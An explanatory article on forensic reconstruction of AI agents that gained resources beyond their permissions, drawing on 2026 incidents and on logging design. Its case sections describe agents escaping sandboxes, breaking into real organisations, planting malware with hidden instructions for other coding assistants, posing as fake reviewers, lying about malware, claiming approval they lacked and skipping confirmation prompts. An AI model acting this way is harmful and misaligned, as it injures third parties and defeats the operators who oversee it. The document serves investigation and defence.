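# Forensic reconstruction of how an AI agent obtained resources outside its permissions

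## AI agents, the records they leave and what an investigation must establish

Forensic reconstruction of an AI agent's acquisitions means finding out how a program that acts on its own obtained something nobody had granted it, such as a password, a copy of a database, an account, money or computing time on someone else's machines. It is a young branch of digital forensics, the discipline that recovers and interprets evidence from computers. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what is, to their knowledge, the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw.

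### An agent at work

An office manager at a small firm asks an AI assistant to order two boxes of printer paper from the usual supplier for less than £40. A plain chatbot would answer with text, but an *agent* works in a loop. Its language model reads the request, picks a step, carries it out through a tool (here a web browser), reads the result and picks the next step, until the order is placed. A *tool call* is one such action together with its output, such as opening the supplier's price list and receiving the text of the page. A *run* is the whole job, from the manager's message to the last step. An order for envelopes the next day would be another run, even with the same model.

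The firm runs the agent, so it is the agent's *operator*. It has put the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. This one lets the agent open only the supplier's website. To sign in there, the agent needs a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of a right to act. The firm's password lets whoever holds it buy paper, change the delivery address or apply for credit. The *scope* of the task, meaning the systems and actions that the request authorises, is therefore narrower than what the agent is able to do.

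Two sets of records build up meanwhile. The agent's software stores a *transcript*, which contains, in order, the instructions, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts (its *chain of thought*), the tool calls and their outputs. The supplier's server keeps a *log*, a time-ordered record of events such as a sign-in at 10:02 and an order at 10:04. If the firm receives a statement a month later for a trade credit account that no one remembers opening, someone will have to compare the two records, because the log doesn't show why the agent clicked where it did and the transcript doesn't cover what the supplier did with the order afterwards.

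### The incidents of 2026 and what the agents took

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research, examines how the agents reasoned and cooperated.

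Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from security exercises that should have had no connection to it, and got into the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew part of its first explanation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In late July, it discovered that an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

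An investigation may concern six kinds of resource: access, data, accounts, money, goods and computing power. Access is the ability to enter a system and act in it. According to OpenAI, its agents gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one of Hugging Face's clusters, a group of machines managed as one. They also took data (four private code repositories) and computing power, by running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers. Redwood Research's web edition of the joint report adds that the agents shared tools for reaching the internet through a sandbox that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up. Mythos 5 opened accounts with an email service and with PyPI, the public registry of Python software, after trying and failing to get money for a phone number. Any agent that holds a payment card or an ordering account can obtain goods, such as the printer paper.

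Owners may not notice that their data have been copied, because the original stays in place. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected the activity. One resource can also lead to another, as when a credential opens an account that gives access to data containing another credential. A resource's *chain of acquisition* is the ordered series of steps by which an agent came to hold it.

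### The phases of a digital investigation

Digital forensics had an established procedure long before AI agents existed. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work into four phases. During *collection*, investigators identify possible sources of data, label and record them, and acquire the data in a way that preserves its integrity. During *examination*, they extract the relevant parts using automated and manual methods. During *analysis*, they use those parts to answer the questions that prompted the inquiry. During *reporting*, they present the results, and may also describe the actions they took, why they chose particular tools and what work remains.

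In the office example, the firm would copy the transcripts of every run in the month, export its bank records and ask the supplier for its log. During examination, it might narrow these records to one run and a dozen tool calls. During analysis, it would match the times and might establish that the agent had ticked a box at the checkout that opened the credit account. In its report, the firm would explain how it reached that finding and which parts nobody could check.

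Collection needs particular care because later phases can use only the data it saves. Kent and colleagues rank sources by their likely value, the effort of getting them and their volatility (how easily the data vanish). Volatility is especially important with agents. For instance, a hard-coded rule in OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. After copying the data, the analyst computes a digest (a short fingerprint calculated from the data) of both the original and the copy and confirms that the two match. Some records belong to other organisations. Kent and colleagues give the example of an internet provider, whose records typically require a court order. An investigation of an agent may need records from a shop, a cloud host or the victim of a break-in. When a source is out of reach, Kent and colleagues advise looking for another that contains some of the same data.

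### Reconstruction, monitoring and testing

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves the term "AI forensics" for work that begins after an incident, must withstand outside challenge, and proceeds with whatever access the investigator can get. Someone monitoring a running agent must decide quickly, on partial information, whether to stop it, whereas an investigator must explain what the agent did and can wait for records from other sources.

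In the UK case, on 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, then reviewed them over the following hours and days to establish which agents had done what. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to agents using an internal software repository as a message board and as a way into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

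In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the incidents had one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored". That is too simple for OpenAI's case, where an alert went off and people looked into it. But by the company's own account, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't recognised the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

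Unlike reconstruction, tests before release examine what a model could do or tends to do under prepared conditions. The two are easy to confuse here because all of these incidents happened while somebody was testing a model. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope.

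### What changes when the actor is a model

The four phases also apply to agents, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the established procedures lack detail on evidence such as prompts, retrieved documents, tool-call traces and a model's weights (the numbers set by training), and that they need extending.

The chain of thought is the most unusual of the new materials, and Gruber and Hilgert find no counterpart to it in traditional software. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a booby-trapped package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then reasoned its way back to the view that everything around it was simulated. The office manager might never see reasoning like this, because several providers give customers only a summary and an encrypted version of the rest. The written reasoning also doesn't establish what a model believed.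 In July Anthropic reported that its models had believed they were in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

Investigators can also use *resampling*, in which they restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing its input, and count how often it acts the same way. One of Anthropic's internal research models had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and the July account credited it for stopping. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the continuations, so its restraint may have been luck. Resampling provides evidence of what a model tends to do, but investigators still need the records to establish what it did during the incident. An outside investigator may not have the right model to restart, because the provider can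 update or retire it without notice.

Restarts differ from one another because a model does not act the same way twice. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still got different traces from OpenClaw: a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of recurring tasks. They trace the variation to three sources:

- the random element in how a model chooses its words and tools;
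- small differences in the text that the software assembles for it from memory and files;
- the changing responses of outside services.

Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts, by contrast, stayed the same from run to run, so they give an investigator more reliable evidence than any expected sequence of tool calls. Failure to reproduce an agent's route is therefore weak evidence that the agent never took it.

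These investigations can involve more records than anyone can read unaided. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others, so a chain of acquisition can begin in one transcript and end in another. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used language models to analyze the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, and produced a timeline in hours rather than the days it would have expected. Anthropic's widest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, while its four incidents involved seven runs.

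### The questions a reconstruction answers

Gruber and Hilgert identify the central problem as the difference between what an agent did and what its user requested, knew or intended. When an agent has a resource it should not have, this problem breaks down into six questions.

1. **What did the agent obtain?** The answer is an inventory, and it should include failed attempts, such as Mythos 5's search for money, because they help to explain the steps that came next.
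2. **Which run obtained it?** The firm may have had thirty runs that month, all signing in with the same password. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intrusion and, when it published its disclosure, still did not know which model had been behind it.
3. **Through which steps?** This is the chain of acquisition, from the first instruction to the moment the agent held the resource.
4. **With whose authority?** A valid credential is not enough to answer this. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential so that they could install software packages, and they used it, without breaking anything, to build their first message board.
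5. **Under which enabling conditions?** Anthropic's exercises had an internet connection by mistake and AISI's had one by design. In some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.
6. **For what reason?** Early answers can be wrong. Working from the two companies' July disclosures, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the Hugging Face break-in as a raid on the place that held the answers to the test. METR's team, with the transcripts in front of it, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked.

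The evidence for these answers varies in strength. Gruber and Hilgert separate the record of an agent's actions from attribution, which only interprets traces already recovered. They sort each action by origin: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is insufficient to decide. The firm's trade credit account might count as a reading of an ambiguous instruction or as the agent's own initiative, depending on whether permission to order from the usual supplier includes permission to accept the supplier's terms.

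## When a resource counts as outside an agent's permissions

Whether the office agent had permission to open the trade credit account depends on what "permission" means. People use the word to mean what an agent can technically reach, what its credentials allow, what its instructions authorise, or what the resource's owner consents to. An agent can have any one of these kinds of permission without the others.

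### Four senses of permission

*Reach* is what an agent can connect to, given how its machine and network are set up. An investigator can confirm from the network settings that the office agent can open only the supplier's website. *Credential rights* are the actions that a system accepts from whoever presents a particular password or token. The supplier's server can check the password, but not whether the manager wanted the action taken.

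*Instructions* set the scope of the task. They include the request, the operator's standing rules and any later correction, but they leave many limits unstated. A manager who asks an agent to order paper, for example, doesn't think to add that it shouldn't apply for credit. Developers also measure whether their models stay within the intended scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that in coding tasks the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, though the rates remained low.

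*Owner consent* comes from whoever has the right to decide about the resource, who may be the operator, a business partner or a stranger. Investigators can look for evidence of consent in contracts, terms of service and what the owner tells them. The table applies all four tests to things the office agent might do.

| What the agent does | Reach | Credential | Instructions | Owner consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
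| Orders two boxes of paper | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has the paper sent to another branch, where delivery is cheaper | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reads other customers' invoices, which a fault on the supplier's site exposes | yes | no | no | no |
| Enters a rival firm's account with a leaked password, because the manager asked it to | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tries to compare prices at a second shop, as the manager suggested | no | none needed | yes | yes |

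An investigator can use the supplier's log to settle the columns for reach and credentials, but not the other two, because a sign-in with the leaked password looks like any other successful sign-in. The investigator needs to know exactly what instructions the run received and who owns what to settle those.

### Hard cases

Take a credential issued for one purpose and used for another. OpenAI's agents did this when they built a message board with the shared credential they had for installing software packages. They could reach the repository, the repository accepted the credential, and OpenAI owned both, so no outsider's consent was at stake. Only the purpose was wrong, and a token seldom carries its purpose with it. An investigator has to look for it in whatever the staff wrote down when they issued the credential, or else rely on what they remember. (Security engineers know a related problem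 as the confused deputy, a program that someone without rights induces to use its own.)

When a service accepts a credential that an agent found in public, this proves only that the credential is valid, not that the agent was permitted to use it. During AISI's exercise, according to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found a token for GitHub, the platform where programmers store and review code. Another laboratory's agent had left the token where anyone could read it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it to check whether a machine inside the exercise was contacting GitHub for updates. AISI also found that one agent had left public instructions inviting others to reuse its accounts, but an agent that had no authority to open an account can't authorize others to use it. GitHub has confirmed that some of the agents' activity broke its terms of service.

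Sometimes the operator leaves a network path open by mistake. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its prompt told Claude that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the *flag*, the hidden text that a player must find to win a "capture-the-flag" exercise. Being told that there was no internet access could imply that everything within reach belonged to the exercise, or that nobody had authorised Claude to use anything on the internet. Anthropic leaned towards the first reading when it called its models' assumption arguably reasonable. It also stressed that Claude had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out. The agents did gain access differently, but that doesn't affect whether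 the organisations they reached had consented.

An older episode involved a similar mistake and caused no dispute. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a capture-the-flag test in which the target machine failed to start. The model searched the network, found a management interface that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI judged this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources once its goal proved impossible. Nobody had authorised this method in advance, but OpenAI owned everything the model touched, so it was entitled to accept the result afterwards.

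The instructions given to Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target by a name that fitted two companies. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise without noticing that a real one used the same name for its website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, discovered that the real one was online, and broke into it. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. An investigator could argue that the wording of the instructions covered this, but the designers plainly did not mean it to, and the real company had not consented.

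In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, and it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognizing that the system was real affects how one judges the model's conduct, but the attack lacked the owner's consent from the first connection, whatever the model believed about the company. An OpenAI model did much the same in an Irregular exercise, where it exploited a basic weakness in a real website and then operated the site with credentials it had found. An investigator's inventory should therefore identify each target by its address and owner, since a name may fit more than one target.

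### A deployed agent that announced its own approval

All of those cases come from security tests, where the goal is to attack something. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case from everyday work at a university laboratory in Cincinnati. The lab ran six agents. The main one, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any command on its machine that didn't require administrator rights. Another, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

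The head of the lab asked both agents about a new developer tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", the reviewing agent objected, and the head of the lab decided to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message. Six hours later the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent replied that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head of the lab, who is bilingual, answered "continué", by which he meant "keep talking".

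The agent replied in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install", and ran the first installation command in the same turn. The command stopped at a confirmation prompt. A minute later, the agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 components, called skills, and overwrote the registry listing the lab's own 17. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine, tried to set up a login, and tried to run a command that needs administrator rights, which the system blocked. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop.

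Reach and credentials are not in question here, because the machine allowed everything except the last command. The head of the lab was the operator, the owner and the source of instructions, so there was no separate owner to ask. The answer therefore depends on the instructions, which were unclear. The standing rules were to ask first about anything the agent was uncertain of, and also to "be resourceful before asking". No rule mentioned installing software. Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continué" was ambiguous in context and could have been read as a soft endorsement.

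Two pieces of evidence still count heavily against the agent. The first is the stand-down message, which covered this tool and which nobody had withdrawn. The second is the order of events. By writing "with your approval", the agent described approval as something it needed, but it ran the command in the same turn, before the head of the lab could give or refuse it. An investigator who read only the agent's message might have recorded that it had sought consent, but the command log shows that it did not wait for an answer.

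The next day, in a routine review, the reviewing agent found and removed the package installed for the whole machine. The full extent of the acquisition emerged only three days after the incident, when a forensic review found the 107 directories and the damaged registry. The paper describes a single case, and it declares a competing interest because Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the events. Its account of the actions nevertheless rests on conversation and command logs, and it treats the agent's later explanations as secondary.

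### The UK AI Security Institute case

AISI's exercise compared an existing *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. Seven models took part between 25 and 28 July 2026. OpenAI describes the task as compromising three connected environments and retrieving a final flag. The prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents how they could or could not use the internet. AISI explains that it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models that had been through alignment training.

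In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found an unrelated project, which it appears to have mistaken for part of the task. It submitted a change containing malicious code. The developer Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on language models, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that sets out what followed over about 34 hours:

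- The agent hid instructions in a bug report, aimed at other people's coding assistants.
- It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented identities and sent five file transfers.
- When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, it denied this, then posted from a second account posing as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

A maintainer refused the change. AISI's web account describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful and says that a suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment. The diagram adds that the agent briefly had access to that environment while this person was testing the code. This access belongs in an inventory of what the agent obtained, however brief and harmless it was.

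The agent used Tor to try to get round GitHub's network restrictions, and this traffic raised the alarm. AISI's general security monitoring picked it up after the fact, because nobody had built monitoring for the exercise itself. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. The later review of all the runs combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert reading.

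The technical report passages that Willison quotes and AISI's web account both give totals of 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, the 17 by Mythos 5 must have come from the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in about 21% of its runs, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the five remaining models. These percentages are weak evidence of how each model tends to behave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions arose from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

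AISI counted actions that went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI's notice, AISI treated GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and were not needed for the task. One counted action can include several steps. The first of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions consisted of reusing the GitHub token, trying to recover an account, working around request limits and registering with outside companies that provide internet addressing and tunnelling (which makes a private machine reachable from the internet). The second was exposing a server that held attack code to the public internet, though the set-up did not work. The figure of 19 therefore counts episodes of behaviour, not the accounts, tokens and machines involved.

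The instructions also varied between runs. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that in several runs, a faulty prompt marked the intended way in as out of scope. The agent should have reported that the rules left no way in, and stopped. Anyone deciding whether the agent exceeded its instructions has to read the prompt it received, because the one AISI meant to write set a different boundary.

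### Whether silence counts as permission

There is a serious argument that the agents in AISI's exercise breached no permission, because a breach requires a limit. AISI gave the agents internet access, turned off the filters, set a task that consisted of breaking into things, and listed what the agents must leave alone, and the maintainer was not on that list. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* confirms from the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up this way attacked real targets. His remark is about what one should have expected, but it also draws attention to the people who configured the test. On this view, calling the actions "unsanctioned" lets AISI set the limit after the event.

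One reply is that permission must come from the resource's owner. AISI could authorise attacks only on its own range, so its silence about the maintainer's project did not permit an attack on it. Even an explicit instruction from AISI to attack the project would not have supplied the maintainer's consent. The law firm Lowenstein similarly describes the summer's three disclosures as cases of an actor under someone's authority moving against "a third party outside the contractual chain".

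Like many programmers, the maintainer had invited strangers to propose changes for honest review. But the agent got its contribution considered by disguising what the code did and who was praising it, and consent to look at a contribution doesn't cover running concealed malware.

A second reply is that people rely on implied limits whenever they give an instruction. AISI named the networks that the agents were to attack and provided the internet for fetching tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by AISI's own researchers, observes that nobody would think to put an unrelated maintainer on the exclusion list, so the maintainer's absence from it doesn't suggest that they belonged to the exercise. People write such lists to cover things an agent might plausibly confuse with the target, because they can't list everyone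 else in the world.

Implied limits invite the suspicion that an investigator is reading them in with hindsight, but there is a way to test for that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 had of its own work just before it submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", and asked eleven models whether attacking the maintainer was within scope. Most consistently answered that it was not. Mythos 5 did worse, and needed about four added clarifications before it more often than not called the attack harmful and out of scope. So most readers of the same material could find the limit, although they had a cleaner version of it than the agent had during the incident. Finding a limit is also different from keeping to it: Mythos 5 often went on attacking in simulations where, when asked, it gave the right answer. (The same study's experiments on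 whether clearer limits would have stopped it belong with the causes of the incident.)

Mythos 5's own answers also count against the argument from silence. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it argued from the maintainer's absence from the exclusion list in fewer than 1% of answers. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer must be staged because responsible designers would never point players at a stranger. The premise of that argument is the implied limit against involving strangers. The model's mistake was to assume that its chosen route was part of the exercise, which is what it needed to show.

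The argument from silence is stronger when the operator owns the resource. If OpenAI exposes a management interface on its own test machine without mentioning it, or a firm never tells its agent whether to accept a supplier's credit terms, no one else's rights are involved, and an investigator may have to report that the instructions were unclear. Some of the actions AISI counted are intermediate cases. A tunnelling company that lets anyone register has arguably consented to any customer who keeps to its terms, so GPT-5.6 Sol's registrations were unsanctioned mainly because AISI regarded them as outside the task. That judgement is disputable, especially if the prompt in that run was one of the faulty ones. No prompt from AISI could have authorised the malicious change to the maintainer's project, because the project's owner had not consented to it.

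## What an agent's logs must record

Investigators had to know which version of the prompt each run had received to decide whether the agents in AISI's exercise had exceeded their instructions. In the Cincinnati laboratory, the order of two log entries showed that the agent hadn't waited for approval. Investigators could settle both points because software had recorded the facts as they happened. Anyone deciding what an agent should log can start from the six questions that a reconstruction answers.

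### One event, field by field

Suppose the office manager's assistant passes the paper order to a second agent that only makes purchases. This agent places the order with a checkout box ticked that opens a trade credit account. A good log would store the tool call that placed the order as one *event*, an entry with named fields.

| Field | Value in the example | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
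|---|---|---|
| Run | purchase-0417 | Which of the month's thirty runs opened the account, since all of them signed in with the same password |
| Parent run | assistant-0391, sixth tool call | Whether the manager or another agent asked for the purchase |
| Model and software | The model requested, the model that answered, the version of the agent's software | Which model to restart for resampling, and whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour |
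| Instructions | Full text of the task; version 7 of the purchasing rules | Whether the action fell within the scope |
| Context | Text of the checkout page; a note from the agent's memory about the supplier | What the agent had read before it acted, including whether the page explained the box |
| Tool and arguments | place_order: two boxes, £36, pay by trade credit, accept terms | What the agent asked the supplier to do |
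| Result | Order accepted, credit account opened | Whether the attempt succeeded and what the agent obtained |
| Credential | Supplier login 2, issued for buying stationery | Whose rights the agent used, and which password to cancel |
| Approval | None; rule 4 allows orders under £40 | Whether a person agreed to this call or a standing rule covered it |
| Stated reason | "Account customers skip the card form" | How the agent explained the choice at the time |
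| Time and position | 10:04:07 to 10:04:09 UTC, twelfth event in the run | Which entry in the supplier's log matches, and what came before the call |

The model field needs two values because an application can request a model by a general name and get its answer from a particular dated version.

An approval is useful as evidence only if the log ties it to a particular call. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider puts down a deposit and pays the user if the agent breaks a stated rule. The software records who or what gave permission, along with the session, the tool and the exact inputs, so permission to send Alice one email doesn't cover another recipient or a changed message. In the office example, rule 4 covers the paper, and the event shows that nobody approved the credit account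 separately.

Some fields stay the same throughout a run, so the log can store them once. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose an "envelope" that the software writes at the start. In their example, an agent that diagnoses database faults, the envelope records the model, the prompt version and the ticket that triggered the agent. It also records who delegated the job (the on-call payments team), under which access policy, and with what permission (only to read that team's monitoring data). Finally, it lists the documents that a search retrieved for the model.

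Vispute and Kadam also want the agent to record a reason for every step. They imagine two runs in which an agent makes the same check on the same database, in one because it is working through the system layer by layer and in the other because it has noticed an error code. The tool calls are identical, so only the recorded reason distinguishes the runs. But the agent writes that reason itself, and Vispute and Kadam accept that it may construct a tidy explanation that doesn't reflect how it made the decision.

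### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert worked out which of these facts a widely used agent actually stores. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time, copied the disk after each, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They then sorted the traces into five "planes":

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the model's written thinking, where the provider releases it, and any change of model during a session.
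- **Identity and configuration:** settings, permissions, the files that describe the agent's character and limits, and its credentials for model providers.
- **Knowledge and recall:** daily notes, longer-term memory, what the agent has learned about its user, and a searchable index of these.
- **Communication:** messages through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, with their attachments.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, and a register of delegated tasks.

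A single transcript can supply evidence for several planes because it holds reasoning, messages and tool calls. OpenClaw records each tool call with an identifier and repeats it on the result, so an investigator can match the two even when other entries come between them.

The taxonomy is mainly useful as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert compared it with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. The investigators in that study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions. They had not treated either as a category of evidence, and AutoGen had by then dropped its runtime logging. But the taxonomy's five planes come from one program, and Gruber and Hilgert have checked them only against published inventories for two others, one of which (the ChatGPT mobile app) isn't an agent.

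Context is the hardest field in the worked event to recover from OpenClaw. The software assembles the model's input afresh from instructions, memory and files, and doesn't keep the assembled text. A list of the files it inserted may be missing or may describe only the latest state. Investigators can recover some of the context from other records. Backups of the settings file carry the date of the last change, so the newest backup from before the incident approximates the settings in force. If the agent read or edited a memory file through a tool, the transcript holds the file's contents at that moment, but it doesn't record changes the user made by hand.

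The transcript also marks each point where the software replaced earlier conversation with a summary, because a summary can omit an instruction. Hua and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta. She blamed such a summary for losing her instruction to wait for approval. An investigator who assumed that the agent could still see the replaced conversation would misjudge what it knew.

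### Parent and child agents

An OpenClaw agent can start subagents, and OpenClaw records the link between parent and child in up to three places. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the child, with the task and the child's session identifier. The session index may name the parent. A separate register lists each subagent with its task and its start and finish times.

Depending on the settings, the software removes a subagent's register entry as soon as the subagent finishes, or by default an hour after creating it, and may also delete the subagent's index entry. Even then, the subagent's transcript often remains on disk, so an investigator can take the session identifier from the parent's call and look for the file.

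In the child's transcript, OpenClaw labels the task that the parent wrote as a message from the "user", the same label it gives to words that a person typed. If the purchasing agent's transcript began "Order two boxes, on account if possible", someone reading only that file could conclude that the office manager had asked for credit. The parent field prevents this mistake.

A parent field would not have been enough for the OpenAI agents, because they took assignments from strangers on their message board. To find out who had told whom to do what, METR's team had to match messages on the board with the tool calls that wrote them. After what the team calls a meticulous search, its analysis agents found the exact call for 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages. If the agents' software had logged a message identifier with each call, a simple lookup would have replaced most of this searching.

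### Traces from the host machine

A transcript contains only what the agent's software wrote. The machine it runs on produces separate evidence, such as running processes, changed files and network connections. OpenClaw's runtime logs, for example, record the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier as the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. OpenClaw applies its 24-hour deletion rule when it starts up, so restarting the agent after an incident can destroy these logs. Investigators should copy them first.

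Vispute and Kadam place three recorders outside the agent's control. One sits in front of each tool and copies every request and response. Another logs each shell command before it runs (a shell is a text interface for giving commands to an operating system). The third records when files appear, change or vanish. After the session, a program compares these logs with the agent's own account to find calls the agent didn't report and reported calls it may have invented. Vispute and Kadam describe an error from their own deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. They have not yet published a systematic test of how often the comparison catches such errors.

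Operators can also collect some evidence without changing the agent's code. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, released version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux applications this way. It records requests between services, along with errors and delays. These records could show that the purchasing agent's machine contacted the supplier at 10:04, but not which instruction caused it to do so.

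Records outside the agent can also cover periods that its transcript has lost. Some of OpenAI's agents ran in containers (isolated environments on shared machines) that occasionally reset, which wiped recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the message board kept the agents' posts. METR's team placed two of its sampled messages inside such a gap. Both came from one agent, which later reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. In another case, an agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript broke off. The transcript contained the call that launched the program, but a log that treats a tool call as finished when the tool returns wouldn't show what the program did afterward.

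### Structured calls and shell commands

How much an investigator can learn from an event also depends on the tool the agent used. The structured place_order call in the worked event records the goods, the price and the method of payment. If the agent had written a program to fill in the supplier's form and run it from the shell, the event might contain only the program's file name and an exit code indicating success. That record would be accurate, but it wouldn't identify the object that the action affected.

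Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents to see what their scheme could have established about each. They used published accounts, not the agents' logs, so their conclusions are about what suitable records would have shown.

What a log can prove about a deletion depends on how the agent carried it out. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. If the agent had used a database tool that its provider had marked as destructive, a log with a record of the call and no earlier permission would have been enough to prove the violation. The case of the Meta director's emails is less certain. If the agent deleted them through an email tool, the log would record each deletion as a separate event, but if it used a shell command, the log would show one unapproved command and not which emails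 it removed.

A logged approval can mislead. A subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder name wrong in a deletion command and erased its user's home directory. Even if a log showed that a user had approved the exact wording of such a command, it wouldn't prove that the user had agreed to lose those files, because the wording doesn't list them.

ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. A networking tool that recorded the destination would have revealed the connection. But a log of structured tool calls would not show a connection opened inside a shell command or the use of the processors, so investigators would need measurements from the host.

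Logs sometimes need to record the type of operation as well as the object it acted on. OpenAI's agents built a message board in a package repository that was on the list of permitted destinations, so checking destinations against that list would not have revealed the misuse. An investigator would also need to know the type of operation, because downloading a package and writing a message both involve the same address.

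Payment records can show that an agent exceeded its permissions, even without evidence of its motive. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The amount and recipient would be enough to show that the payment broke a spending cap, whether or not it was a mistake. By contrast, when another agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its contribution, a log could preserve the full article without settling whether it was defamatory.

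Hua and colleagues also measured the effect of better records. Across three sets of tests, 709 runs contained at least one violation. Using the records that the test software already kept, their checks found a violation in 451 of those runs (63.6%). They changed some of the software to produce more structured records, for instance by giving the agent a tool for requesting permission instead of having it ask in conversation. The number of runs in which the checks found a violation rose to 566 (79.8%).

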